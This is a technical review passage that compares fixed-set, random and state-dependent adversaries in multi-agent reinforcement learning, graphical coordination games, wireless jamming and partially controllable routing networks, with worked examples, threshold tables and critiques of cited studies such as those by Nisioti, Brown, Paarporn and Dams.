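
Each method trained on one million samples with a discount factor of 0.9, and each evaluation used 20,000 steps. Nisioti and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times. All three methods learned to avoid overflow within about 200,000 samples, so a test without attacks would not have revealed a problem with any of them.

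Under attack, the Q-learning policy's return fell sharply once δ exceeded 0.1, whichever attack table the adversary used, and varied more between trials. Minimax-Q's return fell less, and RoM-Q had the highest return against every attack. Without attacks, minimax-Q and RoM-Q earned slightly less than Q-learning. Nisioti and colleagues report these results only in plots, which show the ranking clearly but not the exact gaps.

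An attack probability of 0.1 is less rare than it sounds. Over a full episode of 50 steps, it means five takeovers on average.

The policies rank this way because of the loads they keep. Q-learning postpones work to avoid its cost, so both queues stay close to capacity. The adversary exploits this by making one node push tasks onto the other. It captures node 1 when node 1's load is low, and node 2 when node 1's load is high. When the adversary attacked at every step, the queues overflowed often under the Q-learning policy, and more often at node 2, which the lowest-cost plan relies on.

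Minimax-Q keeps loads low to moderate, which leaves the adversary few tasks to push from one node to the other. The attack built from its Q-table mostly keeps nodes idle so that new tasks fill them. The policy's weakness is that it lets a node sit idle when only one task is waiting. RoM-Q has both nodes execute tasks often, which leaves more room for new arrivals. RoM-Q stayed in the safe region most of the time, even when attacked at every step.

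Nisioti and colleagues conclude that a controller should account for how vulnerable each node is if the adversary chooses its victims. The experiment only partly supports this. For any given Q-table, RoM-Q's value is the lower of the two values that minimax-Q could assign, depending on which node it treats as the opponent. RoM-Q is therefore more pessimistic in every state, and this general pessimism may account for some of its lead. Nisioti and colleagues also don't state which node minimax-Q treated as the opponent. A useful baseline would be a fixed rule that executes every task as soon as it arrives. If that rule did as well as RoM-Q, the advantage would come from keeping queues short, not from identifying the weaker node.

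### An attack that looks one step ahead

The adversary consults its table again at every step, so it may target node 1 at one step and node 2 at the next. It is state-dependent even at δ = 1. The experiments don't require an adversary to keep its earlier choice, although the paper's introduction could suggest otherwise, since it describes adversaries that arrive at a random time and then select their targets.

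A perfect state-dependent adversary would do at least as much damage as any fixed-set one. This adversary is not perfect, for two reasons.

The adversary relies on a Q-table built for the controller, and the Q-learning policy's table doesn't account for later attacks. This makes the adversary short-sighted, and it sometimes orders a node to execute a task. Execution carries an immediate penalty, so it can look like the worst action for a single step, but it also shortens the queue that the adversary would need to overflow later. Nisioti and colleagues defend the short horizon by arguing that attackers of critical systems want to do the most damage quickly. They contrast it with *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020), which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy that minimizes the team's total reward.

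The other flaw is that the attack assumes a clever reply from healthy nodes that can't give one. The policy is frozen and the nodes act simultaneously, so a healthy node carries out its planned action whatever the captured node does. In another invented state, suppose that the trained policy keeps both nodes idle and that the adversary is considering node 1:

| Node 1, captured | Node 2 idles | Node 2 executes | Best reply |
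|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Executes | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Off-loads to node 2 | −90 | 9 | 9 |

The procedure compares the best replies and makes node 1 execute, since 7 is the lowest value. But node 2 will idle, so off-loading would have caused an overflow worth −90. An attacker that knows the frozen policy should look only at the column for the action node 2 will actually take. This would need no more computation and, by the table's values, would never do worse.

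The network's rules limit the return under a persistent attack. Suppose an adversary captures node 1 at the start of an episode and keeps it idle. Node 2 cannot remove tasks from node 1, so the fourth arrival causes an overflow, after eight steps on average. The total reward is at most 16 in each step before the overflow and at most 8 − 100 = −92 in the final step. The expected return is therefore at most 7 × 16 − 92 = 20, compared with 700 without attacks. This bound holds for every policy, including RoM-Q.

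The worst-case return at δ = 1 is therefore at most 20 for all three methods, against both fixed-set and state-dependent adversaries. Any measured return above 20 would reflect a weak attack as well as the quality of the defence. The ranking of the three policies still holds for the attacks that Nisioti and colleagues ran, but it isn't a ranking by worst-case return.

### The missing fixed-set test

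In a fixed-set test, the tester would restrict the adversary to node 1 for one whole run and to node 2 for the next, then report the lower of the two returns. In each run, the tester would train the adversary against the frozen policy, as Littman trained his challengers. The tester could even compute the best attack exactly, because there are only 16 load combinations and the adversary has four actions in each.

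If the adversary held its node for the whole episode, the test would say little about the policies, since all of them would fail. Shorter captures would be more informative. Suppose that the adversary seizes one node at a random moment and idles it for three steps, during which the other node sends it nothing. The chance of an overflow depends on the load it finds:

| Load when the capture begins | Chance of overflow within three steps |
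|---|---|
| 3 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 0 |

RoM-Q would probably do better on this test too, because it keeps the queues short. The test would also measure the size of that advantage and cover sustained attacks, which random timing rarely produces.

The experiment also lacks a random adversary. Running one at the same δ would measure how much the choice of node matters. In the first worked example, that effect is the difference between 4 and 6.

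Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, ran something close to the missing test on teams in three simulated tasks, including a StarCraft battle. They froze each trained policy and, for each agent, trained a separate worst-case adversary that controlled that agent for the whole episode. They averaged the results over the attacked agents, which gives a score against random fixed sets. The lowest result, from the most damaging choice of agent, would have given the fixed-set score.

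Li and colleagues also object to how methods such as RoM-Q prepare for attack. They classify the work of Nisioti and colleagues as seeking an "ex ante" solution, a policy that guards against every possible adversary at once without working out which agent has been captured. In their alternative, each agent keeps estimating which agent is the adversary from what it has observed so far, so it can cooperate with those that still seem reliable. In their experiments, this method did about as well as a standard one when there were no attacks and better under worst-case attack.

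The estimate is useful only if the captured agent keeps its role long enough for the others to identify it. Li and colleagues assume the agent keeps that role for the whole episode, but the adversary of Nisioti and colleagues can change nodes before such an estimate settles.

### What caution costs

Researchers often object that training against the worst case makes a policy too cautious, so it performs worse when attacks are weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and argues that real attacks are often weaker than the worst case, because attackers must get past protected sensors and may lack the means to find the best attack. The attacks in that paper distort the controller's observations rather than capture nodes, but the objection applies equally to RoM-Q, which prepares a policy for an attack at every step.

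In the two-node network, the loss in reward was small because most of the work has to be done at some point anyway, so little is lost by doing it early. A policy that executed every task where it arrived would lose 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 per step, or 0.5 more than the ideal plan. Over 50 steps it would earn 675, about 4% less than the optimum. An overflow halfway through an episode incurs the penalty of 100 and forfeits about 350 in future rewards. Giving up 25 per episode is therefore worthwhile if it prevents such an overflow in more than about one episode in 18.

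This is a favourable case for worst-case training. In a power grid, the equivalent of a short queue might be spare generating capacity that an operator has to pay for all year. The small penalty in the experiment is evidence mainly about networks in which safe states are easy to maintain.

Liu and colleagues propose to keep several policies and choose between them during operation. At the start of each episode, the controller draws one policy at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards each has earned so far. Over T episodes with n policies of at most H steps each, and rewards between 0 and 1, they show that the average shortfall from the best single policy in the collection is at most

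2H · √(n log n / T)

With three policies, this bound falls below a tenth of the maximum episode reward only after about 1,300 episodes. Performance in practice may be much better than the bound, and their tests on simulated robots were favourable. But the controller learns which policy to avoid by incurring losses with it, which makes it a poor fit for a system in which one overflow means a blackout. It would also add little in the two-node network, where RoM-Q was the best of the three policies under attack and only slightly behind without an attack.

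*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the adversary that chooses its target but adds a penalty, c, for each attack. During training, a component called the Switcher uses the state to select whether an agent should malfunction and which one. Because each malfunction incurs the penalty, the Switcher learns to intervene only where the damage exceeds c. In the first worked example, capturing node 1 lowers the value by 6 and capturing node 2 lowers it by 2, so the Switcher would capture only node 1 if c were 5 and neither node if c were 7. As c falls to zero, the Switcher can gain from attacking in every state, which is the assumption behind RoM-Q.

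In a simulated road network, the Switcher concentrated its attacks on intersections and on the points where cars enter or leave. To test whether this selectivity mattered, Mguni and colleagues replaced it with a random trigger that spread malfunctions evenly over agents and states. In a pursuit task, the team trained with the learned Switcher performed much better. This supports RoM-Q's idea that training should focus on the most damaging node, and suggests that it should also focus on the most damaging moments. Adding the method to a standard algorithm raised final returns under malfunctions by 11% in the road network, 21% in the pursuit task and 45% in a foraging task. These figures come from only three training runs per setting. Faults in the tests also occurred with a set probability at each step, so the results don't show how the teams would perform against an adversary that times its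 attacks.

Other recent work defines the worst case differently. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* considers an attacker who can corrupt any group of up to k agents after deployment, and extends robustness to games in which the agents have different goals. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, take the worst case over possible errors in the model of the environment, with no corrupted agents.

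Mguni and colleagues also compared their method with that of Li, Guo and colleagues, first with faults that always struck the same agent and then with faults that could strike any agent at any step. The two methods performed about equally when the faulty agent stayed the same, but the method of Mguni and colleagues did better in all four environments when the faults moved between agents. This would be expected if the method of Li, Guo and colleagues depends on identifying an agent that stays faulty. However, the moving faults also differed from those in training, while the fixed ones did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of moving the faults from the effect of using unfamiliar ones.

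## Fixed, random and moving adversaries on a ring of learning agents

Brown and colleagues compare the fixed-set, random and state-dependent adversaries on the same network, with equal budgets.

The agents under attack follow a simple learning rule in a game rather than a trained reinforcement learning policy. The rule requires no prior training, has no Q-function and does not account for future rewards. But it stays the same during the attack, as a frozen policy would, so the adversary faces a similar problem.

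### The game and the learning rule

Each agent chooses between two conventions, x and y. Two neighbours who both choose x get 1 + α each, two who both choose y get 1 each, and two who disagree get nothing. Here α is the payoff gain from x and is positive. (The first section used the same symbol for the adversary's policy, which is unrelated.) An agent's payoff is the sum over its neighbours. The agents do best if they all choose x, but they can get stuck all choosing y, because an agent who switches to x alone loses 1 for each neighbour.

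The agents revise their choices by log-linear learning. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, list wind farms, sensor networks and task assignment among its applications. At each step, one agent chosen at random reconsiders while the others stay as they are. It picks x with probability

P(x) = e^(βU(x)) / [ e^(βU(x)) + e^(βU(y)) ]

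where U(x) and U(y) are its payoffs from each option, given what its neighbours are doing now. The parameter β measures how rational the agents are. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at high β they nearly always take the better option. Their occasional mistakes are useful because they let the group escape from all-y.

The adversary appears to each of its k targets as an extra neighbour, an impostor who always plays y. This adds 1 to the target's payoff for playing y.

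Brown and colleagues judge the outcome by stochastic stability. A state is strictly stochastically stable if the system is almost certain to be in it once β is high enough and enough time has passed. Without an adversary, all-x has this property for every positive α. The adversary wins if it makes all-y strictly stochastically stable instead. Each adversary has a threshold, the value of α below which it can win, and a higher threshold means a stronger adversary.

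### A fixed set on the ring

A ring of n agents has n links, and each agent has two neighbours. If the adversary's targets never change, the game has a potential, a number for each state that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff when that agent switches actions. Here the potential is the sum of the payoff on each link, plus 1 for every targeted agent who plays y. *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate* (2024) shows that, under log-linear learning, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to e^(β × potential). As β grows, the probability of the state with the highest potential approaches 1.

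All-x has potential (1 + α)n, and all-y has potential n + k. All-y has the higher potential when α < k/n, so k/n is the fixed-set threshold.

To reach this threshold, the adversary must also ensure that no mixture of x and y has a higher potential than all-y, which it does by spreading its targets evenly. Suppose it has ten targets on a ring of 20 agents and α = 0.4. All-y has a potential of 30 and all-x has 28. If the ten targets are adjacent, the state in which they play y and the other ten agents play x has a potential of 9 + 10 + 9 × 1.4 = 31.6, so half the ring stays with x. If the targets are evenly spaced, all-y has the highest potential.

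Brown and colleagues also prove that a fixed-set adversary's threshold on any network is at most k, the number of targets, divided by the number of links. With five targets among ten agents, the threshold is 1/2 on a ring but at most 1/9 if every agent is linked to every other, since that network has 45 links.

### Random targets

When the targets change at random, the game no longer has a potential. Brown and colleagues instead compare how hard it is to leave each of the two uniform states, all-x and all-y. A mistake that lowers an agent's payoff by d has probability of about e^(−βd), and d is called the resistance of that step. The resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances of its steps. Under random attack, the uniform states are the only ones on the ring that can last if agents make no mistakes, so at very high β the system spends nearly all its time in whichever is harder to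 leave.

For the ring to leave all-x, one agent must switch to y. It earns 2(1 + α) from its two neighbours by staying with x. If the adversary is targeting it at that moment, it earns 1 by playing y, so the resistance is 2(1 + α) − 1 = 1 + 2α.

To leave all-y, one agent must switch to x. If the agent isn't a target then, it gives up 2 from its neighbours and gets nothing in return, so the resistance is 2.

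After the first switch, either convention can spread without further mistakes, provided α is below 1. An agent with one neighbour playing x and the other playing y earns 1 + α from x. It earns 2 from y if it is a target and 1 if it isn't, so it prefers y only when it is a target. Both cases keep occurring because the adversary keeps changing its targets.

All-y is therefore harder to leave if 1 + 2α < 2, which gives a threshold of 1/2. (One line of the paper's proof swaps the two resistances, but the comparison that follows it has them the right way round.)

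The ring's threshold is the same for every number of targets k from 1 to n − 1. When an agent reconsiders, it is a target with probability k/n. This probability does not depend on β, so it affects how long a route takes but not its resistance. Brown and colleagues prove that the threshold is independent of k in this range on every network. When k = n, the adversary reaches every agent at every step, and the ring's threshold rises to 1.

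### Targets that depend on the state

A state-dependent adversary with one target can place its impostor next to any agent playing y and help y spread. Leaving all-x then has resistance 1 + 2α, as under random attack. One impostor cannot stop x from spreading in both directions, so leaving all-y still has resistance 2, and the threshold is again 1/2.

With a second target, the adversary can partly defend y. When a single x appears among the y agents, the adversary targets both of its neighbours. Each neighbour earns 2 from y and 1 + α from x, so switching has resistance 1 − α. Once two agents play x, the adversary needs one of its impostors to attack and can no longer guard both ends. Leaving all-y therefore has resistance 2 + (1 − α) = 3 − α, which exceeds 1 + 2α if α < 2/3.

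Three targets are enough for the adversary to attack with one and guard both ends of the run of x with the other two. After the first switch to x, the next n − 2 agents each switch with resistance 1 − α, and the last one, with x on both sides, switches with zero resistance. The total is 2 + (n − 2)(1 − α), which exceeds 1 + 2α if α < (n − 1)/n. More targets do not help the adversary until k = n, because any agent that is not targeted can leave all-y with resistance 2, and no placement of the impostors can raise the resistance of each later step above 1 − α.

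For a ring of ten agents, the thresholds are:

| Targets k | Fixed set | Random | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A random attack is stronger than a fixed set at k = 1, equally strong at k = 5, and weaker at k = 8. The state-dependent adversary is never weaker than either, as expected from the general ordering of the scores.

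### Why the order changes

With one fixed target on the ring, the first switch from x to y still has resistance 1 + 2α. But the impostor can't move along the ring as y spreads. Each of the next n − 2 agents has one neighbour playing y, one playing x and no impostor, so it loses α by switching. The whole route from all-x to all-y has resistance 1 + nα, compared with 2 for the route back. On a ring of ten with α = 0.3, these resistances are 4 and 2, so all-x is stochastically stable. A random adversary can target each of those agents when its turn comes, which lowers the resistance of the route to all-y from 4 to 1.6.

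A random adversary cannot keep agents at y after switching them from x. Its targets keep changing, so each y agent at the edge of a run of x will eventually choose its action again without an impostor beside it. Brown and colleagues call such adversaries "all offense and no defense". A fixed-set adversary with many targets influences most of the ring permanently, which makes it harder for x to return almost everywhere.

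An adversary can combine fixed and random targeting without watching the agents. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues analyse a partly static policy that targets some agents permanently and gives each of the rest a chance of being targeted. With t permanent targets, its threshold on a ring is t/(t + 1). The permanent targets slow the return of x, while the moving ones help y spread. With four permanent targets and one random target on a ring of ten, the threshold is 4/5, compared with 1/2 if all five are permanent or all five are random. A tester who runs only a fixed-set and a random adversary could therefore pass a system that fails against a mixture of them.

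### How long is the long run?

Brown and colleagues checked the thresholds numerically on a ring of three agents with k = 1, where the threshold is 1/3 under fixed attack and 1/2 under random attack. At α = 0.25, below both thresholds, the long-run share of agents playing y rose with β under both adversaries, apparently towards 1. At α = 0.375, between the thresholds, the share rose with β under random attack and fell under fixed attack.

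They then simulated a ring of ten agents with β = 2, starting from all-x, and measured the average time until the ring first reached all-y. They varied k from 1 to 9 and α from 0.2 to 0.6. The thresholds predicted these times poorly. The fixed-set and random adversaries took similar times over most of the range, although their thresholds at k = 1 differ by a factor of five. They differed most clearly at k = 1 and α of 0.4 or more, where the fixed-set adversary took at least twice as long. With few targets and a large α, the state-dependent adversary was at least ten times faster than the other two. It also improved sharply between k = 2 and k = 3, when it gains enough targets to attack and defend at once.

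The agents' frequent mistakes help to explain why fixed and random attacks give similar results. At β = 2 and α = 0.4, an agent with one neighbour playing x and one playing y chooses y 31% of the time without an impostor and 77% of the time with one. The fixed-set adversary can therefore make progress towards all-y even among agents it does not target. The measure also favours attack over defence, because it stops when the ring first reaches all-y and ignores how long the ring stays there.

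At higher β, the long run can be too long to matter. Under random attack, the run of y agents grows when an agent at its edge reconsiders with an impostor and shrinks when one reconsiders without, so growth has odds of k to n − k. Multiplying these odds along the route from all-x to all-y gives the long-run odds of the two states at high β:

probability of all-y / probability of all-x ≈ (k/(n − k))^(n−1) · e^(β(1−2α))

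As β grows without limit, the second factor determines the outcome, which is why k drops out of the threshold. At realistic values of β, the first factor can matter far more. With n = 10, k = 1 and α = 0.4, the random adversary is below its threshold and should win. But the first factor is about one in 390 million, so all-y becomes the more likely state only when β exceeds about 99. With k = 8 and α = 0.6, the adversary is above its threshold and should lose, yet all-y remains more likely until β exceeds about 62. The check with three agents was unlikely to reveal this problem because the first factor in that case is 1/4.

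One random target is as effective as nine only in the limit, so the number of random targets matters a great deal in any system that runs for a limited time. The ranking at k = 1 also needs a caveat. At α = 0.4 and β = 25, random attack does much better than fixed attack, but all-x is still millions of times more likely than all-y under both.

Later work has tried to replace the limit with results for finite times. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) compares the game with a second one to derive a lower bound on the probability that all agents play a given action at a given time. When an adversary remembers past states, payoffs can depend on history, and *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022) points out that it is unclear how to apply resistance calculations in general to such games.

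### Knowing the network or being able to move

Brown and colleagues measure only whether the adversary can establish all-y. An adversary that wants to do the most damage may prefer a mixture, since neighbours who disagree earn nothing. Paarporn and colleagues study this kind of adversary on large rings and let the impostors play either x or y. They measure efficiency, which is the total payoff in the worst stochastically stable state divided by the best possible total. All-y has an efficiency of 1/(1 + α).

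They separate two advantages, knowing the network and being able to change targets. For α = 0.5, their formulas give these efficiencies:

| Share of agents targeted | Fixed, network unknown | Fixed, network known | Moving, network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.80 | at most 0.58 | 0.67 |

In general, an adversary that moves blindly does more damage than a fixed one that knows the ring if the share of targets is below α. It does less if the share is above α, and the two do equal damage at α. This agrees with the crossing at k/n = 1/2 that Brown and colleagues found, but the crossing point now depends on the game because the adversary has a different aim. A defender who expects few impostors should therefore make it hard for them to move, and one who expects many should try to conceal the network.

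The first column understates the threat because Paarporn and colleagues score a fixed adversary that doesn't know the network by the least damaging placement of its targets. The random fixed sets of earlier sections would instead be scored by their average. On a large ring, some of those sets would happen to put many targets close together and convert part of the ring, so the average efficiency at 20% would be below 1.

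An adversary that can move in response to the state needs far fewer targets than a fixed one. At α = 0.5, the most damaging pattern that any of these adversaries can sustain alternates runs of five y agents with runs of two x agents, and its efficiency is 0.52. A fixed adversary must target six of every seven agents to sustain it. One that moves in response to the state needs to target only two of every seven, because it can wait until a run starts to shrink and then defend its ends.

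Paarporn and colleagues ran simulations on rings of up to 30 agents, with β = 25 and a million steps per run. The results for informed adversaries came close to the theoretical limits as the rings grew. But these runs began in the state the adversary wanted, so they tested whether it could keep the system there but not whether it could move the system there from another state. With α = 0.5, the first switch away from all-x has a probability of about e^(−50) per step, so a ring that started in all-x would almost certainly have stayed there for all million steps.

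The ring is also unusually easy to attack. If each agent is instead linked to the r nearest agents on each side, an adversary that doesn't know the network can do no damage once α reaches 1/r, however many targets it has. With two neighbours on each side, α = 0.5 is enough to prevent damage. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) examines how the shape of the network interacts with β.

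### Defending against the wrong attack

A defender can also change the agents' learning rule. In *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019), the operator chooses the payoff gain that agents use when they decide, which may differ from the true gain. Exaggerating the benefit of x makes it harder for an adversary to get agents to switch away from x.

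A broad attack gives every agent one impostor, which plays either x or y. A focused attack forces some of the agents to keep a prescribed choice forever, which is close to a fixed-set adversary with full control of its nodes. Risk is the largest share of the best attainable total payoff that the system can lose, over all connected networks and all attacks of a given kind.

If the perceived gain equals the true gain, focused attacks pose no risk, because the free agents respond optimally to the captured ones. A perceived gain above 3/2 removes the risk from broad attacks, but agents may then keep playing x even when their captured neighbours all play y. For example, if the true gain is 0.25, a perceived gain of 0.25 gives a broad risk of 0.6 and a focused risk of 0, while a perceived gain just above 3/2 gives a broad risk of 0 and a focused risk of about 0.5.

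Choosing between the settings at random improves the trade-off. A fair coin toss between these two gives an expected broad risk of 0.3 and an expected focused risk of about 0.25, while a single setting that keeps the focused risk near 0.25 has a broad risk of 0.4. As with the coin-tossing relay controller in the first section, this helps only if the attacker must commit before the draw. The improvement is also an average, so an operator who draws the wrong setting still faces its full risk.

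The adversary's aim can matter as much as its method. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020) compares a malicious adversary, which minimizes the total payoff, with an advertiser, which tries to get as many agents as possible to play y. The operator chooses how to link the agents before the attack. If the adversary is weak, the operator loses little by planning for the malicious type, because a simple line of agents is close to optimal against both. If the adversary is moderately strong, the best network depends on its type.

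Take an invented case under their rules, with 160 agents, 80 links, α = 1 and a cost of 0.6 to any agent that plays y. The adversary has 150 impostors and may attach several to one agent. The operator can link the agents in 80 separate pairs or put all the links in a dense cluster of 14 agents and leave the others isolated. Without an attack, either network earns 320. Under attack, the totals are:

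| Network | Malicious adversary | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| 80 pairs | 160 | 160 |
| Dense cluster of 14 | 115 | 232 |

Against the pairs, both adversaries spend three impostors on each pair and convert 50 pairs. Against the cluster, the malicious adversary spends 89 impostors to convert it because that is where the payoff is. The advertiser leaves the cluster alone because it can convert more agents by spending one impostor on each isolated agent. An operator who plans for the malicious adversary but faces the advertiser gets 160 when 232 was possible. An operator who plans for the advertiser but faces the malicious adversary gets 115 when 160 was possible.

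## Jammed links and misrouting nodes in communication networks

The adversaries on the ring can influence only a limited number of agents, but they act at every step. A wireless jammer can instead be limited in time, able to block every link at once but only part of the time. *Jamming-Resistant Learning in Wireless Networks* (Dams, Hoefer and Kesselheim, 2013) compares jammers that choose when to block with one that blocks at random. It proves that links can learn to cope with either kind, and that the difference between the two can be small.

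### The bounded and the stochastic jammer

The network has n links, each with one sender and one receiver. In every time slot, each sender either transmits or stays silent. A transmission succeeds only if the interference from other active links stays below a limit, and the goal is to maximize the total number of successful transmissions. Even without a jammer, finding the largest set of links that can transmit together is NP-hard, so Dams and colleagues have each link learn separately. Each link receives feedback only on whether its own transmissions succeeded, which doesn't distinguish jamming from interference.

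Let δ be the share of slots that the jammer blocks and f = 1 − δ the share it leaves free. (The paper uses δ for the free share.) A bounded jammer may block any slots, as long as it blocks at most a share δ of every window of T′ or more consecutive slots. An exact jammer blocks exactly that share. A stochastic jammer blocks each slot with probability δ, independently of the others.

With δ = 0.5 and T′ = 10, the bounded jammer can never block more than five slots in a row. The stochastic jammer has no such limit and blocks six or more of any given ten slots about 38% of the time. It is therefore not a special case of the bounded jammer, even though both block half the slots on average if the bounded jammer uses its full allowance.

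These jammers block all links at once. Dams and colleagues also define individual versions, which can block different links in different slots but are subject to the same limit on each link.

### How the links learn

Each link divides time into phases of T′ slots and either transmits in every slot of a phase or stays silent. It scores a phase +1 if it transmitted and at least a fraction f/2 of the slots succeeded, −1 if it transmitted and fewer succeeded, and 0 if it stayed silent. A bounded jammer must leave at least a fraction f of the slots in every phase unjammed. A phase can therefore score −1 only if other links interfered in more than a fraction f/2 of its slots, so the link can treat that score as evidence of interference.

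The links use these scores in a no-regret method. A link's regret is the gap between the score it earned and the score it would have earned by always transmitting or never transmitting, whichever is better. A no-regret method makes the average regret per phase shrink towards zero. One such method, Randomized Weighted Majority, keeps a weight for each choice, lowers the weight of a choice that does badly, and picks each choice with probability proportional to its weight.

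Low regret limits how badly a link can perform. Never transmitting would have scored 0, so a link with almost no regret must have succeeded in about half or more of the phases in which it transmitted. If it transmitted in less than a quarter of the phases, interference must have spoiled at least a quarter of all phases, which is a sign that its neighbours were busy. With less interference, always transmitting would have scored clearly better.

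Dams and colleagues combine these facts in a linear program and show that the links achieve at least

c · f · OPT

successes per slot on average, where OPT is the most that could succeed in one slot without a jammer and c is a constant that depends on the interference model.

Against an exact jammer, even perfect scheduling achieves only f · OPT on average, so the links' throughput is within a constant factor of the best possible. Against a bounded jammer, the guaranteed throughput is the same, but the proven factor is of order 1/f because the jammer may block fewer slots than it is allowed to, which raises the optimum but not the guarantee. For example, if f = 0.1 and the jammer blocks nothing, perfect scheduling achieves OPT, while the guarantee remains c · 0.1 · OPT.

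### Why random and chosen slots give similar results

For the stochastic jammer, Dams and colleagues use a concentration argument. The number of free slots in a run of T slots is a sum of independent random draws, and its average is fT. By a Chernoff bound, the probability that this number is far from its average falls exponentially as fT grows.

Suppose that f = 0.2. Over 100 slots, the jammer leaves 20 free on average, with about a one in four chance that the actual number exceeds this by more than an eighth. Over 10,000 slots, the average is 2,000, and an excess of one eighth would be more than six standard deviations. After a number of slots of order ln(n)/f, the optimum against the stochastic jammer is, with high probability, at most 9/8 of the optimum against an exact jammer. The number of phases that the jammer spoils also stays close to its average, by the same argument, so the constant-factor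 guarantee still holds against the stochastic jammer. The proof also requires the links to reach an average regret of at most 1/(4n) per phase, which takes Randomized Weighted Majority a time polynomial in n.

The agreement depends most on the limit on every window, which guarantees each phase its share of free slots whichever slots the jammer blocks. If T′ is unknown, the links can learn after every slot instead, and the proof then uses only the free share of the whole run. But the factor for a bounded jammer worsens from order 1/f to order 1/f², or from 10 to 100 when f = 0.1, ignoring constants.

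The objective also matters because it counts successful transmissions, which makes ten lost slots in a row no more harmful than ten scattered ones. In the load-balancing network, by contrast, a run of attacks could cause an overflow that ended the episode. The 9/8 comparison also applies only to jammers that hit all links at once and so cannot choose which links to attack.

Dams and colleagues simulated 200 links, but only with stochastic jammers. With δ = 0.2 and all links jammed at the same time, throughput in the free slots settled within about 50 slots and then reached the optimum. The simulations therefore support the learning method but don't test it against a jammer that chooses when to jam.

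The links also need a reasonable estimate of the free share f. If they assume at least twice the true value, a bounded jammer can make them mistake jamming for interference and stop transmitting. In a simulation with a stochastic jammer and a true f of 0.35, links that assumed 0.2 learned more slowly but still approached the optimum. Links that assumed 0.6 reached a reasonable throughput, while those that assumed 0.7 tended to stop transmitting. As with the robust learner of Klima and colleagues, expecting too many attacks is safer than expecting too few. Dams and colleagues also give a method for when f is unknown, in which all links start together and use an estimate of 1/2 in half of the phases, 1/4 in a quarter of them, and so on.

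### Time budgets and node budgets

The bounded jammer has a time budget, which limits how often it may act, while the attack budget k is a limit on the number of nodes. The two budgets can allow the same number of attacks and still have very different effects.

In a hypothetical network of 20 links that don't interfere with each other, each link can carry one packet per slot, and packets arrive at each link at a rate of 0.8 per slot. One adversary blocks all 20 links in 10 of every 100 slots. Another blocks two links permanently. Both block 200 of the 2,000 link-slots in every 100 slots. Under the first attack, each link can still carry 90 packets per 100 slots, which is more than the 80 that arrive, so it can clear its backlog. Under the second, the two blocked links carry nothing, and their combined backlog grows by 160 packets every 100 slots.

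Even Dams and colleagues' individual bounded jammer couldn't carry out the second attack, because it must leave every link free for a fraction f of each window. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover an adversary that controls a fixed set of links, however small the set.

Control engineers also use time budgets. As with the jammers, limiting how often attacks can happen lets them treat random and deliberate attacks in the same way. In *Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses* (2016), an attacker may block transmissions between a controller and the system it controls at any moment, and may use the system's state to choose when. The only restriction is a cap on the ratio of attacked transmissions to all attempts. Random losses, malicious losses and mixtures of the two all satisfy one condition with different parameters, so a guarantee based on that condition covers all three.

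### Nodes outside the operator's control

Some nodes may be outside the operator's control at every step. For example, a company may run its own routing software on some nodes but depend on other organizations' routers to connect them. In *Optimal Network Control in Partially-Controllable Networks*, Liang and Modiano (2019) assume that these uncontrollable nodes follow a fixed policy that the operator doesn't know. The operator sees what these nodes did only at the end of each time slot.

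These nodes stay the same throughout, as under a fixed-set adversary, but no one has chosen them, or their policy, to do the most damage. They can still defeat a good algorithm such as backpressure (also called MaxWeight), a standard routing method that sends packets towards neighbours with shorter queues. If every node follows it, backpressure supports as much traffic as any method could. In one example, node 1 must send packets to node 4, either through nodes 2 and 3 or through node 5. Node 2 immediately passes everything to node 3, which keeps it all. Because node 2's queue is always empty, backpressure keeps sending packets there, and none of them reach node 4.

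Liang and Modiano measure success by rate stability. A network is rate stable if, for every queue, the expected length divided by the elapsed time tends to zero:

E[Q(t)] / t → 0

If a queue is rate stable, packets leave it at the same long-run average rate as they arrive, but the queue can still grow without limit. For example, a queue that grows like the square root of time is rate stable, although it would hold about 1,000 packets after a million slots. Rate stability ensures that almost all packets get through eventually, but it doesn't limit how long any of them wait.

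Their first algorithm, Tracking-MaxWeight, is for uncontrollable nodes that ignore queue lengths, such as routers that always use the shortest path. In each slot, the operator plans routes for all nodes, including imagined actions for the uncontrollable ones. It then updates two sets of virtual queues. One set records how long the queues would be if every node had followed the plan, and the other records the accumulated difference between what the plan had the uncontrollable nodes send and what they actually sent. This difference changes the priority of each link in the next plan.

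In the example, the plan at first has node 3 forward packets to node 4. Node 3 sends nothing, so the difference on that link grows until the plan stops using the link. The backlog that node 2 had hidden then appears in the virtual queues, and the operator learns to use node 5.

Liang and Modiano prove that Tracking-MaxWeight achieves rate stability whenever the controllable nodes have some routing that would balance every queue. They tested it in a network where one uncontrollable node split packets at random between two routes and another served two flows at random. The main flow could carry at most 25 packets per slot. Backpressure's queues became unstable at about 40% of that load, while Tracking-MaxWeight kept them stable at 99%.

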